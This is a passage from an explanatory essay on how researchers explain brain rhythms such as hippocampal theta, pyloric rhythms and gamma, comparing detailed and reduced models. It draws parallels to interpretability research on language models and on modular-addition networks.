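All the pyramidal cells in this network had identical properties, so the rhythm might have depended on those exact values. To test this, Skinner and colleagues created a database of 10,000 variants of the cell and built networks from different subsets. When a subset covered the original values, the theta rhythm continued. In the other networks, the rhythm's frequency and power depended more on how much current a cell needs to fire than on the strength of its adaptation or rebound. One network of weakly adapting cells oscillated at 15 Hz, above the theta band, but the researchers think it involves the same mechanism.

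The two properties that explained theta in 2017 now seemed to be conditions for it, with little control over its frequency. Skinner and colleagues proposed "inhibition-based tuning" instead. A pyramidal cell has its own firing rate for a given input, and a volley of inhibition advances or delays its next spike, depending on when the volley arrives. In the 15 Hz network, the cells would have fired faster on their own, and inhibition mostly delayed their spikes. In a 13 Hz network, the cells were slower on their own, and inhibition could advance their spikes. These calculations applied a single pulse to a single cell, so tuning remained a hypothesis about the network.

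### A tenth of the full-scale model

In *Linking minimal and detailed models of CA1 microcircuits* (preprint 2020, final version 2021), Chatzikalymniou, Gumus and colleagues applied these ideas to the full-scale CA1 model by Bezaire and colleagues. That model takes too much computing time for a wide search, so Chatzikalymniou's team cut out a segment with a tenth of its cells, including 31,150 pyramidal cells and all eight types of interneuron.

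At first the segment produced only weak, noisy theta. The researchers chose what to vary by comparing the detailed model with the reduced one. The two differed most in the outside excitation and in the connections between pyramidal cells, which were more than 700 times as strong in the detailed model. The researchers varied the strength of both in the segment, each time choosing the rate of random input that gave the most theta. Some combinations produced a much stronger rhythm.

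The researchers concluded that the pyramidal cells start theta. In some networks these cells burst at theta frequency while most interneurons had no regular rhythm, and the pyramidal cells' input current did not look periodic. As in the full-scale model, theta disappeared without the connections between pyramidal cells. One reviewer objected that theta is hard to see by eye even in the raw field potential, and asked for a spectrum of the input current, which the researchers agreed to provide. Without checking that spectrum, we can't rule out that a weak theta rhythm in the current is driving the cells.

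They also concluded that input current to the pyramidal cells sets the frequency. Across 50 versions of the segment, the absolute correlation between net current and frequency was 0.9, and each extra nanoampere (nA) of excitation was associated with a frequency about 0.7 Hz higher. But the networks also differed in their connection strengths and input rates, so the correlation doesn't establish that the current caused the differences in frequency.

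The segment did not support the reduced model's account of why pyramidal cells burst. Chatzikalymniou and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation alone can't explain how the detailed model's pyramidal cells start the rhythm, because those cells show no apparent adaptation. The researchers suggest that a membrane channel that opens when a cell is inhibited could explain it, but they did not test this.

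### Using an experiment to choose between settings

Several settings of the segment gave strong theta, and Chatzikalymniou and colleagues compared two of them in detail. In the first, the synapses carrying outside input to the pyramidal cells were relatively weak, so those cells needed frequent input spikes. The same input reached most of the interneurons, which became very active. This network oscillated at 6.7 Hz. In the second, the synapses were stronger, so the pyramidal cells needed fewer input spikes, and the interneurons stayed fairly quiet. This network oscillated at 3.7 Hz.

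Both rhythms were about equally strong, so the researchers couldn't use strength to tell which setting was more realistic. They therefore silenced the PV cells in each. Theta collapsed in the network with active interneurons but grew stronger in the other. Silencing PV cells optogenetically weakens theta in real tissue, so they preferred the setting with active interneurons.

The comparison is informative because the two settings gave opposite results, but it relies on one set of experiments. One reviewer called the conclusion speculative because nobody knew how general the experimental results were, and the researchers agreed to revise it. Another reviewer pointed out that the researchers had matched only the direction of the change, although a model this detailed could have allowed a quantitative comparison.

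Silencing the PV cells was also the main evidence that inhibition regularises theta. In the first network, the silencing cut the rhythm's power without changing its frequency, which fits the idea that inhibition tunes the rhythm. However, the preprint is inconsistent about how the silencing affected fluctuations in the pyramidal cells' input, a further piece of evidence. It describes them as smaller in one place and larger in another.

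### What the reviewers disputed

The journal *eLife* published three reviews of *Linking minimal and detailed models of CA1 microcircuits* with the researchers' replies. One reviewer largely accepted the reasoning, but the other two doubted that comparing these models could establish a mechanism.

The third reviewer argued that agreement between two models is not validation, and that both should be tested against experimental data. The researchers replied that the reduced model's prediction about connections held in the detailed model, which they treated as a "biological proxy". This is a fair answer for the connections, because the builders of the detailed model took their numbers from anatomy. In that model, a PV basket cell connects to a given pyramidal cell with probability 0.0031, and a pyramidal cell connects to a given PV basket cell with probability 0.0015. The first probability is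 higher, as predicted, but the ratio is about 2, compared with 15 in the reduced model.

The detailed model is a less convincing proxy for the real currents. Its pyramidal cells receive about 1.3 times as much excitation as inhibition, while real pyramidal cells receive much less excitation than inhibition during theta. Chatzikalymniou and colleagues still call the model's balance consistent with experiment, because the ratio of excitation to inhibition is higher in its PV cells than in its pyramidal cells.

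The same reviewer objected that cutting out a segment is not a systematic reduction, and that without one "the two models are simply two different models". The researchers agreed that it was not systematic, but defended the segment as a realistic piece of tissue, since experiments had shown that parts of the hippocampus can oscillate separately. That justifies studying the segment, but it doesn't connect the segment to the reduced model. Bos and colleagues, by contrast, calculated their eight equations for the cortex from the properties of the full network, so when a prediction fails, they can look for the approximation responsible. A disagreement between the two theta models can't be traced this way, because neither was calculated from the other.

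Two reviewers also questioned whether a model with 10,500 cells was minimal. The third wrote that such big networks made it hard to gain any profound insight. The researchers said that only a large network can produce the large excitatory currents that experimenters measured in PV cells. But they had already found a way to represent 30,000 pyramidal cells with 10,000 by adjusting the connections, so the size of the network was at least partly a choice.

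The most serious dispute was about what makes a pyramidal cell fire in the reduced model. The researchers plotted the voltage of a few cells alongside the inhibition those cells received. Spikes could come just before a volley of inhibition as well as just after, so the researchers concluded that inhibition did not specifically cause the spikes. The reviewer read one of the plots as evidence that it did. On this reading, each volley leaves a slightly stronger rebound than the last until, after several volleys, the rebound is strong enough for a spike. The spike may then come before the next volley and still depend on the earlier ones.

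The published reply does not address this point specifically, but one could test it by rerunning the simulation from the same starting state, with the same random input, and deleting the last few volleys to a single cell. If the reviewer is right, the cell should not fire, whereas it should still fire, perhaps earlier, if inhibition only adjusts the timing.

The researchers said they would split the manuscript in two, and the tests with varied pyramidal cells appeared separately in Skinner and colleagues' paper.

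### Four populations and the CCK basket cells

The group's next reduction was more drastic. *Cholecystokinin-expressing (CCK+) basket cells are key controllers of theta-gamma coupled rhythms* describes a firing-rate model with only four populations: pyramidal cells, bistratified cells, PV basket cells and CCK basket cells. The researchers chose these using further simulations of the full-scale model. By varying the connections, they predicted that CCK basket cells control the coupling of theta and gamma more than PV basket cells do. *eLife* called the results useful but judged the evidence for this main claim incomplete.

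One reviewer could not tell where the rate model's 24 parameters had come from. Another noted that nobody knew how accurately the reduced model reproduced the detailed model's behaviour, so the reduced model's predictions about control might be badly distorted.

The detailed model also had a problem. Cortical synapses usually have a strength below about 5 nanosiemens, but a few connections in the full-scale model have strengths of 50 to 100. These include the connections between pyramidal cells and those from CCK to PV basket cells, both of which the study had found to be critical. If these values are wrong, the error carries over to the reduced model. The researchers replied that the full-scale model was an imperfect proxy and that they wanted to get testable predictions from it, not to validate it.

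In *Cell-type-specific contributions to theta-gamma coupled rhythms in the hippocampus*, Sengupta, Talidou and colleagues (2025) answered some of these criticisms with a later version of the rate model. An automated search found 200 sets of connection strengths that produced both rhythms. With each set, removing any one of four particular connections eliminated theta, as in the full-scale model. They then analysed pairs of cell populations mathematically and found that pyramidal and bistratified cells together oscillated at theta frequencies, while PV basket cells paired with either pyramidal or CCK basket cells produced gamma.

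The CCK basket cells now had a narrower role. In all ten parameter sets that Sengupta and colleagues examined closely, the coupled rhythms never began if these cells were silent from the start, and a brief burst of CCK activity started them. But in seven of the ten, the rhythms continued when the researchers silenced the cells midway. In those seven, the circuit without CCK cells can either rest or oscillate, and the CCK cells switch it from rest to oscillation. Silencing the CCK basket cells partway through a run of the full-scale model would show whether this is also true there. The newer study still does not measure the rate model's error, and its four required connections come from the model whose synaptic strengths the reviewer had questioned.

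### Replacement models for language models

Interpretability researchers can measure this kind of error by running a language model and its simpler stand-in on the same text. Most layers of a language model contain attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of units that processes each position in the text separately. Many of these units respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained substitutes for the MLPs, called transcoders. A transcoder approximates an MLP's output using a large set of features. Only a few features are active at once, and people can often tell what each one represents.

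A replacement model is a language model with transcoders in place of its MLPs. The best replacement for an 18-layer language model predicted the same next word (or part of a word) as the original in 50% of test cases. The test excluded cases where the original's prediction was wrong or had a very high probability. Small errors can also accumulate from layer to layer, so *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, replaced all 32 MLPs at once and compared the finished images.

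To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed and add an error term at every layer and position, equal to whatever the transcoders got wrong there. They use this local replacement model to draw an attribution graph of how the features, input words and error terms affect one another and the output. For example, their language model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows features for the first letters of the last three words feeding a feature for saying "DAG".

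The error terms guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, so this match is no evidence that the graph is right. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only for the given input. The error terms can also account for much of the model's output. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related kind of circuit in which removing the error terms severely disrupted the model.

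Researchers therefore score how much of a graph depends on errors. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from input to output entirely through features. The completeness score also gives partial credit to paths that pass through an error term. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on two small language models.

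The choice of score matters. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed a single fact in a language model but kept the old transcoders. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06 because the error terms absorbed most of the misfit. On prompts about other facts, neither score changed much. The researchers could therefore see where the replacement model had stopped working, which the theta modellers had no way to do.

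Even an accurate replacement may contain structure that the original doesn't use. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares transcoders with a much simpler replacement that keeps only an MLP's most active units and adds a small trained correction. The transcoders reproduced the MLP's output more accurately, but the simpler replacement gave predictions closer to the original model's. Some of what the transcoders captured therefore made little difference to the model's behaviour.

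Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features closely match single units of the MLP. In their smallest set of transcoders, about 94% of these features reappeared when they retrained from a different random start, compared with roughly 9% of the other features. An explanation that relies on those other features might change if someone retrained the transcoder.

### When a simple model describes a complex one correctly

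The theory of causal abstraction gives a precise condition for when a simple model correctly describes a complex system. We first specify which states of the system correspond to which values in the simple model. The description is correct if, for every intervention under consideration, intervening on the system and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the simple model.

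Suppose someone proposes that a network adds three numbers by computing S = x + y and then S + z. Correct answers don't support this over any other order of addition. An interchange intervention can test the proposal by running the network on 1, 2, 3 and then on 4, 5, 6, and copying the activity that supposedly represents S from the second run into the first. If the proposal is right, the first run's answer should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a short survey, traces this kind of test to the first work that applied causal abstraction to AI models.

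Large networks rarely pass such tests perfectly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes approximate abstraction as the aim of research on them, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a formal account of degrees of faithfulness. A simple measure would be the share of interventions that have the predicted effect. Ameisen and colleagues similarly check their attribution graphs by altering features in the original model. The effects mostly matched the graphs qualitatively.

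The same test could be used to check the claim that input current sets theta's frequency. One could inject a steady inhibitory current, about 4 nA according to the fitted line, into the pyramidal cells of the segment version that oscillated at 6.7 Hz, so that their net input matched that of the 3.7 Hz version. If net current alone sets the frequency, the rhythm should slow to about 3.7 Hz. If it stays near 6.7 Hz, the correlation came from something else that differed between the networks.

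A simpler model has to preserve the feature of the rhythm under study, but it can change other details. The fly's three-neuron circuit failed to preserve changes of speed. In the two theta models, the connections between pyramidal cells could differ 700-fold without harm, as long as they had the same effect on whatever the explanation refers to.

The simpler model also has to respond as the detailed one does when someone changes the parts that the explanation names. In the 2017 model, adaptation ends each burst of the pyramidal cells, and weakening it should have a predictable effect. The detailed model's pyramidal cells have no apparent adaptation, so this part of the explanation does not carry over, even though both models produce theta. Pyramidal cells could still start the rhythm in both. Modellers could find out how much else carries over by making the same changes to both models and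 counting how often theta's frequency and power respond in the same way. This would also give the reviewers an estimate of the missing error.

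## One rhythm from many parameter settings

Several settings of the theta model gave equally strong rhythms, and pruning the same nerve cord could produce different circuits. Biologists call it degeneracy when different parameters or mechanisms produce the same behaviour. Degeneracy makes rhythms harder to explain, because an explanation of one working circuit may hold only for that circuit's settings. The best-known demonstration uses a circuit of about ten neurons that controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters.

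### Twenty million versions of a lobster circuit

The pyloric rhythm repeats about every 1.5 seconds in lobsters, and three groups of neurons fire in turn during each cycle. One group is a pacemaker that bursts without any input. It inhibits the other two groups, called LP and PY, which fire once the inhibition wears off, LP before PY. The pacemaker produces the beat alone, so the beat is not emergent, but the order and timing of the three bursts depend on the whole network.

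In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced this circuit to three model cells connected by seven inhibitory synapses. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY from an earlier database of nearly 1.7 million model neurons. Each synapse could be absent or have a strength of 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens (nS), and the three synapses onto PY could also have a strength of 1 nS. Combining the 150 sets of cells with the 135,000 sets of synapses gave 20,250,000 circuits. Simulating them all took several months.

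They judged the results by two standards. The looser one required only that the pacemaker stop before LP started, that LP start before PY started, and that LP stop before PY stopped. About 4 million circuits, or 20% of the total, passed. The stricter one used 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, and required every feature to lie within two standard deviations of the average in recordings from 99 lobsters. Only 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, passed.

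These circuits had very little in common. All 150 sets of cells could produce the rhythm with suitable synapses. Six of the seven synapses appeared at every strength from absent to 100 nS. The seventh, from LP to PY, exceeded 3 nS in only 0.1% of the circuits that passed, and it is also weak in real animals.

The stricter standard still allowed any period from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds, so Prinz and colleagues checked whether the circuits varied because their rhythms did. They picked three circuits and, for each, collected all the others that came within 10% of it on all 15 features. The three groups had 534, 633 and 207 members, and within each group most synapses still covered the full range. Only the pacemakers differed clearly between the groups, because the pacemaker largely sets the period. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports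 a similar result from another model of the circuit. Even among versions with closely matched timing, seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

The number of parameters suggests why so many settings can produce the same rhythm. Each of the three model cells has eight membrane conductances, which set the strengths of its currents. Adding the strengths of the seven synapses gives 31 parameters that can vary. The 15 features all follow from six numbers: the period, the lengths of the three bursts, and the delays before LP and PY start. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* makes the general argument that many circuits share an output because a circuit has many more parameters than its output has dimensions.

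The 2.2% figure depends on which cells and synapse strengths the researchers included, so it is not the chance that a random circuit would work. They also selected cells whose timing already favoured the right firing order. After weak inhibition, an LP cell had to resume firing within 250 ms and a PY cell after 300 to 500 ms. The simulation also does not show that living lobsters use the whole range of working settings. Earlier measurements had found that currents in the same neuron differ severalfold between animals, but a real circuit must also keep working when hormones and other modulators change its properties, which may rule out some settings.

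### Why average values can fail

Modellers often set each parameter to the average of measurements from several animals. The resulting model can fail when parameters compensate for one another. Suppose a cell bursts properly only if the product of two conductances is between 14 and 18. A cell with conductances of 2 and 8 works, and so does one with 8 and 2. Averaging them gives 5 and 5, whose product is 25, so the average cell fails. This happens because the working combinations lie along a curve, and the midpoint between two points on a curve is usually not on the curve.

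In *Failure of averaging in the construction of a conductance-based neuron model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) randomly varied the five voltage-dependent conductances of a model neuron and collected the versions that fired one spike per burst. A neuron built from the average conductances of this collection fired three spikes per burst.

The same problem could affect the full-scale models of the hippocampus, which combine measurements from many studies. If such a model fails to produce theta, the combination may be wrong even if each measurement is correct. One remedy is to measure several parameters in the same animal. Another is to keep a population of working models, as Prinz and colleagues did, and test each claim on all of them.

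### Escape and release

Circuits with different parameters can work the same way. In the pyloric model, LP tends to fire before PY because it recovers from inhibition faster, and many combinations of connection strengths allow that. A rhythm is harder to explain when circuits with the same wiring and similar output work in different ways.

Two neurons that inhibit each other can take turns firing, as in the half-centre model of walking. How they switch turns depends on the synaptic threshold, the voltage above which a neuron inhibits its partner.

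If the threshold is low, the silent cell becomes active on its own, which theorists call escape. Inhibition switches on an inward current in the silent cell, called the H current, which slowly raises its voltage. When the voltage passes the threshold, the cell starts to inhibit its partner and shuts it off.

If the threshold is high, the silent cell cannot reach it while the inhibition lasts. It can become active only when the active cell's voltage falls below the threshold and the inhibition stops, which theorists call release.

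In *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation and modulation*, Morozova, Newstein and colleagues (2022) built such circuits from pairs of living crab neurons. A computer read both voltages and injected the currents that inhibitory synapses and H channels would have produced. Neither neuron fired on its own, so the rhythm came from the pair. The researchers could choose the mechanism by setting the threshold, so they knew which mechanism was at work before they ran any tests.

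They classified each circuit by the quantity (V − θ)/V, where V is the average voltage of the two cells and θ is the threshold. Values below −0.038 counted as escape and values above 0.105 as release. For example, an average of −48 mV with a threshold of −52 mV gives −0.08, and an average of −42 mV with a threshold of −36 mV gives 0.14.

| Change | Escape circuits | Release circuits |
|---|---|---|
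| Stronger H current | Faster | Slower |
| Stronger inhibition | Slower | Slower |
| Added modulatory current | No change (0.24 Hz) | Slower (0.29 to 0.22 Hz) |
| Warming from 10 to 20 °C, artificial currents unaffected | Frequency steady | 9 of 15 stopped oscillating |
| Same warming, artificial conductances doubled | Frequency steady | Slower |
| Same warming, conductances and their speeds doubled | Much faster | No significant change |

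The two mechanisms explain the opposite responses to the H current. In escape, a stronger H current lifts the silent cell to the threshold sooner. In release, it keeps the active cell's voltage up for longer, which delays the swap. Stronger inhibition slowed both kinds of circuit, so that test could not have distinguished them.

Temperature is a less reliable test. Which type of circuit kept a steady frequency, escape or release, depended on how the artificial currents responded to heat. Experimenters would often not know this for a natural circuit. Escape circuits also often failed when warmed if their two cells differed greatly in excitability.

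For some parameter settings, the escape and release circuits had statistically indistinguishable frequencies and spike counts. Morozova and colleagues conclude that it is practically impossible to identify the mechanism from undisturbed spiking. This may be slightly too strong, since cells were active for about 20% of each cycle in escape circuits and 42% in release circuits. But short bursts can have other causes in an unfamiliar circuit, so the response to a perturbation is better evidence.

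Escape and release are also the ends of a continuum. At intermediate thresholds, circuits showed features of both mechanisms, and the two cells of one circuit could switch in different ways. With a threshold of −40 mV, the strength of the H current did not affect the frequency. Such a circuit can't be classified as purely escape or purely release, and Morozova and colleagues think that these mixtures are common in nature.

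### The Clock and the Pizza

A similar claim about artificial networks has held up less well. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Small networks trained on this task often learn to represent the numbers as points on circles. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues concluded that such networks then add the two angles. This requires multiplying the angles' sines and cosines, as in cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and attention heads can do that multiplication.

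*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method the Clock and proposes that some networks use another, the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the positions of the two numbers, which gives a point inside the circle. On a 12-hour face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 is in the direction of 3, and the midpoint of 7 and 11 is in the direction of 9. Both pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and every pair with that sum has its midpoint on the line through 3 and 9, so the network can find the sum from the line. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8 but a different sum.

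The two methods score each possible answer c differently. The Clock's score is cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The Pizza multiplies this by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so its scores differ less between answers when the inputs are far apart on the circle. Using several circles with different spacings reduces this problem, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

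Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59. In one network, they held attention constant. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in that network's scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. They also measured how independent the correct answer's score was of the distance between the inputs, with 1 meaning fully independent. This measure was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. As they increased the influence of attention, networks changed from Pizza to Clock. Only 34% of all their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, so most fell outside the comparison.

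Two later papers by overlapping groups argue, in different senses, that the methods are not really different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both as versions of one general method that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that any number from 0 to 90 can be identified by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For instance, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. In the trained networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of neighbouring positions on one circle, and several circles together single out the answer. On this account, a Clock and a Pizza could still be different circuits that carry out the same general method.

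Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, concluding that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. They examined a Clock network and a Pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues, and found that the first layer of neurons after attention represented the averaged point in both. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in each group of neurons. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same result with either kind of attention.

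The stronger claim is more informative because the test of the first layer could have failed, whereas a loose enough template can fit almost any network. The test did give a different result for a design that received the two numbers side by side and kept both positions separate. Even in that design, averaging the two positions gives the same disc of points as in the other networks.

Zhong and colleagues had good evidence that the final scores differed, but less evidence of how the neurons produced them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they checked what the MLP computes only by listing its output for every input. The networks may therefore share a representation in the first layer and still differ in how much the distance between the inputs affects the final score. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still cites the pair as showing that one task has several algorithms,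 though it also mentions the 2025 unification.

### Comparing training runs

Researchers can measure degeneracy in artificial networks by training many of them on the same task. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks per task, using 30 random starting points for each of 96 combinations of architecture and settings. In one task, a constant input specified the frequency of the sine wave the network had to produce.

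The researchers first measured how well a linear transformation could align the activity of two networks. By this measure, the networks clustered by architecture, and an untrained network could resemble a trained one with the same architecture more than trained networks with different architectures resembled each other. The measure apparently reflected a network's architecture more than the solution it had learned.

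The dynamics were much more alike. In the sine-wave task, each oscillation circled a single fixed point, a state that would persist if nothing disturbed it. When the researchers linearised the equations around that point, the same method used to find the onset of a rhythm in the Wilson–Cowan model, they found an oscillation whose frequency followed the requested one, with small differences between architectures. In a memory task, the networks also shared a pattern of fixed points, but the researchers had discarded networks with an unusual number of fixed points. These made up less than 10% of the population, so discarding them overstated the agreement only slightly.

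Agreement between training runs can also come from the training method. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) explains that ordinary training is biased towards simple dynamics, sometimes so strongly that every network ends up with effectively the same solution. Penalising networks for resembling earlier ones produced solutions with different dynamics. So even if 30 runs agree, the task may allow other solutions.

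Ordinary tests can also miss differences between networks. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes networks that learned the same task but extrapolated differently beyond it. Those differences helped sort the networks into a handful of types. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks with adaptive time constants* (2026), networks trained to switch between rhythms developed several internal structures for the same task, but the relative independence of the neurons behind the theta rhythm largely persisted across runs.

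Schiffman (2026) argues in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* that researchers should look for and explain such shared features. He trained three small transformers to predict a sequence in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Their weights were almost unrelated, but in each network he found a three-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional activity that was enough for the task. Removing it reduced accuracy to chance. The subspaces were nearly perpendicular across networks, but a change of coordinates aligned them almost perfectly.

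The dynamics within each part closely matched the true probabilities of the sequence. This is strong evidence of a common solution, but it says little beyond the task itself, because any network that predicts the sequence well must capture those probabilities. A comparison of three modular-addition networks was more revealing. All three represented adding 1 as a rotation, but they used different sets of frequencies. Schiffman also found that, with further training, he had to remove more and more dimensions to reduce performance to chance, while the number sufficient for the task stayed about the same. The same ablation method can therefore give different results at different stages of training.

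### Explaining a group or an individual

Researchers can still explain a degenerate system, but they have to say whether an explanation covers all the working versions or only one of them. The claim that modular-addition networks rotate is about the whole group. If a researcher also lists the five frequencies at which one network rotates, that list describes only that network, and the frequencies may well differ after the next training run.

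An explanation of what all the versions share can support predictions about versions that nobody has examined. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports such tests on 100 pyloric models with different parameters and similar output. The general finding, stated in its title, does not depend on any one setting. But such a claim applies only to the kinds of models sampled. The pyloric results cover cells that rebound at suitable speeds, and the recurrent network results cover solutions that ordinary training finds.

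Shared features may also explain only part of a rhythm's behavior. The escape and release circuits share mutual inhibition, an H current and a threshold within the cells' voltage range. These features explain why both circuits alternate, but we can't tell from them whether a stronger H current would speed up or slow down a particular circuit.

Answering that question requires an explanation of the individual system, which supports predictions about interventions on that system only. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives an example from the language model Llama-3.1-8B. To add within a cycle, such as the months of the year, the model first computes an ordinary sum in base 10 and then maps it back onto the cycle. According to the paper, other models may not work this way. But a single AI model can matter a great deal. Unlike lobsters, which differ from one another, all copies of a model have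 the same weights, so an explanation of one applies to all of them until someone retrains the model.

When the working versions fall into several types, a researcher can look for the variable that separates them. In the crab circuits, that variable is the position of the threshold within the cells' voltage range. A stronger H current speeds up the rhythm if the threshold is near the bottom of this range and slows it down if the threshold is near the top. This rule covers both types and makes a definite prediction for each circuit, provided its threshold can be found.

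## Rival explanations and the experiments that separate them

Researchers knew the mechanism in advance in the crab circuits of Morozova and colleagues, but they don't for natural rhythms. Several models often reproduce the same rhythm, and to choose between them researchers need a discriminating prediction, an observation that one model predicts and its rival rules out. Such predictions have been hard to find in two long disputes, one about gamma and the other about a faster hippocampal rhythm called the ripple.

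### What PING and ING predict

PING needs the loop between excitatory and inhibitory cells, while ING needs only inhibitory cells acting on one another. Both can produce a 40 Hz rhythm with plausible settings, so experimenters have had to tell them apart by something other than frequency.

| Observation or experiment | PING | ING |
|---|---|---|
| Order of firing in each cycle | Excitatory cells first | Inhibitory cells first, or both together |
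| Block excitation onto inhibitory cells | Gamma stops | Gamma continues if the inhibitory cells have another source of drive |
| Steady light on inhibitory cells | Excitatory cells fall silent and gamma stops | Gamma starts or continues |
| Steady light on excitatory cells | Gamma starts | Gamma may start, because excitatory cells drive inhibitory ones |
| Silence inhibitory cells | Gamma weakens | Gamma weakens |

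Silencing inhibitory cells can't decide between the accounts, and driving excitatory cells can do so only in combination with other evidence.

The firing order is more informative. *Cell-Type and State-Dependent Synchronization* explains that in PING the excitatory cells must fire first because their spikes trigger the inhibitory cells. In ING the inhibitory cells can fire earlier because connections among them act relatively fast. In earlier recordings from the hippocampus, frontal cortex and visual areas, the excitatory cells led. Ichim, Barzan and colleagues (2024) likewise report in *The gamma rhythm as a guardian of brain health* that many experimenters have seen a volley of excitation followed by one of inhibition.

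The excitatory cells' lead favours PING but doesn't prove it. The lead shows that these cells fire early enough to trigger the inhibitory cells, but not that the inhibitory cells would not have fired without them. Ichim and colleagues consider it unclear whether the two mechanisms coexist or compete in living animals.

### Driving gamma with light

The first experiments to control each cell type separately appeared in 2009. In *Driving fast-spiking cells induces gamma rhythm and controls sensory responses*, Cardin, Carlén and colleagues (2009) put a light-sensitive channel into either the excitatory cells or the inhibitory PV cells in the part of the mouse cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. They then flashed 1 ms pulses of light at rates from 8 to 200 Hz.

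Pulses to the PV cells at 20 to 80 Hz strengthened the field potential at the same frequency. Slower pulses had no effect, even though the cells fired on every pulse. Pulses to the excitatory cells at 8 to 24 Hz strengthened the field potential, but faster ones did not.

This is weaker evidence for ING than it seems. The excitatory cells followed fast pulses less reliably than the PV cells did, so the comparison at 40 Hz was uneven. Flashing a light 40 times per second also imposes a 40 Hz rhythm. Cardin and colleagues partly dealt with this second problem by flashing light at the PV cells at random, with frequencies spread evenly over a broad range, and again only gamma grew stronger. The circuit therefore resonates at gamma frequencies, but it may not generate gamma by itself.

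They also ran a test for which the two accounts predict different results. When they blocked the receptors for fast excitation, the light-induced gamma largely disappeared, although the PV cells kept firing (four sites in four animals). ING predicts that gamma would persist, because the light was still driving the inhibitory cells.

The field potential may exaggerate this loss. Inhibitory current depends on how far a cell's voltage is from the level at which the current reverses, which was about −68 mV in these cells. Without excitation, the cells probably rest near that level, so even strong rhythmic inhibition would produce little current for the electrode to detect. Later experimenters avoided this problem by recording inhibitory currents from cells held at a different voltage.

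Gradually brightening light is a better test than pulses because it imposes no gamma frequency. *A dynamical computational model of theta generation in hippocampal circuits* reviews such experiments in mouse somatosensory cortex, the CA3 region of rat hippocampal slices, and monkey motor cortex. In all three, gamma appeared once the light passed a certain brightness, and its frequency then stayed the same or rose slightly. PING predicts this result, but ING could also produce it if the excitatory cells supplied enough steady drive to the inhibitory ones.

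In *Parvalbumin neurons and gamma rhythms enhance cortical circuit performance* (also 2009), Sohal, Zhang and colleagues used one colour of light to excite pyramidal cells in the mouse prefrontal cortex and another to inhibit PV cells. Flashes to the pyramidal cells set off gamma, and inhibiting the PV cells reduced its power by 20%. The reduction was small partly because only about 41% of the PV cells carried the light-sensitive protein, and the light suppressed about 65% of the spikes in those cells, which would have removed about 27% of all PV spikes. The experiment is good evidence that gamma depends on PV cells, but it doesn't separate the two accounts because both predict this.

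In their other main experiment, they built an artificial PING loop in a brain slice. They drove a pyramidal cell with irregular artificial excitation. Each time the cell fired, a flash of light activated nearby PV cells, which inhibited it about 3 ms later. This increased the power of the pyramidal cell's firing in the gamma band but not at lower frequencies. Feedback through PV cells is therefore enough to turn irregular input into gamma-frequency firing, at least in the four cells they tested. An intact cortex may also produce gamma by ING.

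### Different results in different regions

Experiments since 2020 have given different answers in two neighbouring regions. In *Parvalbumin and Somatostatin Interneurons Contribute to the Generation of Hippocampal Gamma Oscillations*, Antonoudiou, Tan and colleagues (2020) used slices of mouse CA3, in which the drug carbachol produces gamma at 30 to 40 Hz. When they drove PV cells with 40 Hz pulses of light, the rhythm followed the pulses in 14 of 18 experiments. When they drove them with strong, steady light, gamma power fell to 9% of its original level and the rhythm vanished in 17 of 23 experiments.

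Pulses of light test whether a cell type can pace a rhythm, while steady light tests whether it can generate one. During the steady light, the PV cells kept firing while the excitatory cells were suppressed, but no rhythm appeared, as PING predicts. ING might still be right, because the PV cells' firing rates varied widely, with the middle half between 17 and 109 spikes per second, and cells with such different rates are hard to synchronise. More even drive might have produced a rhythm.

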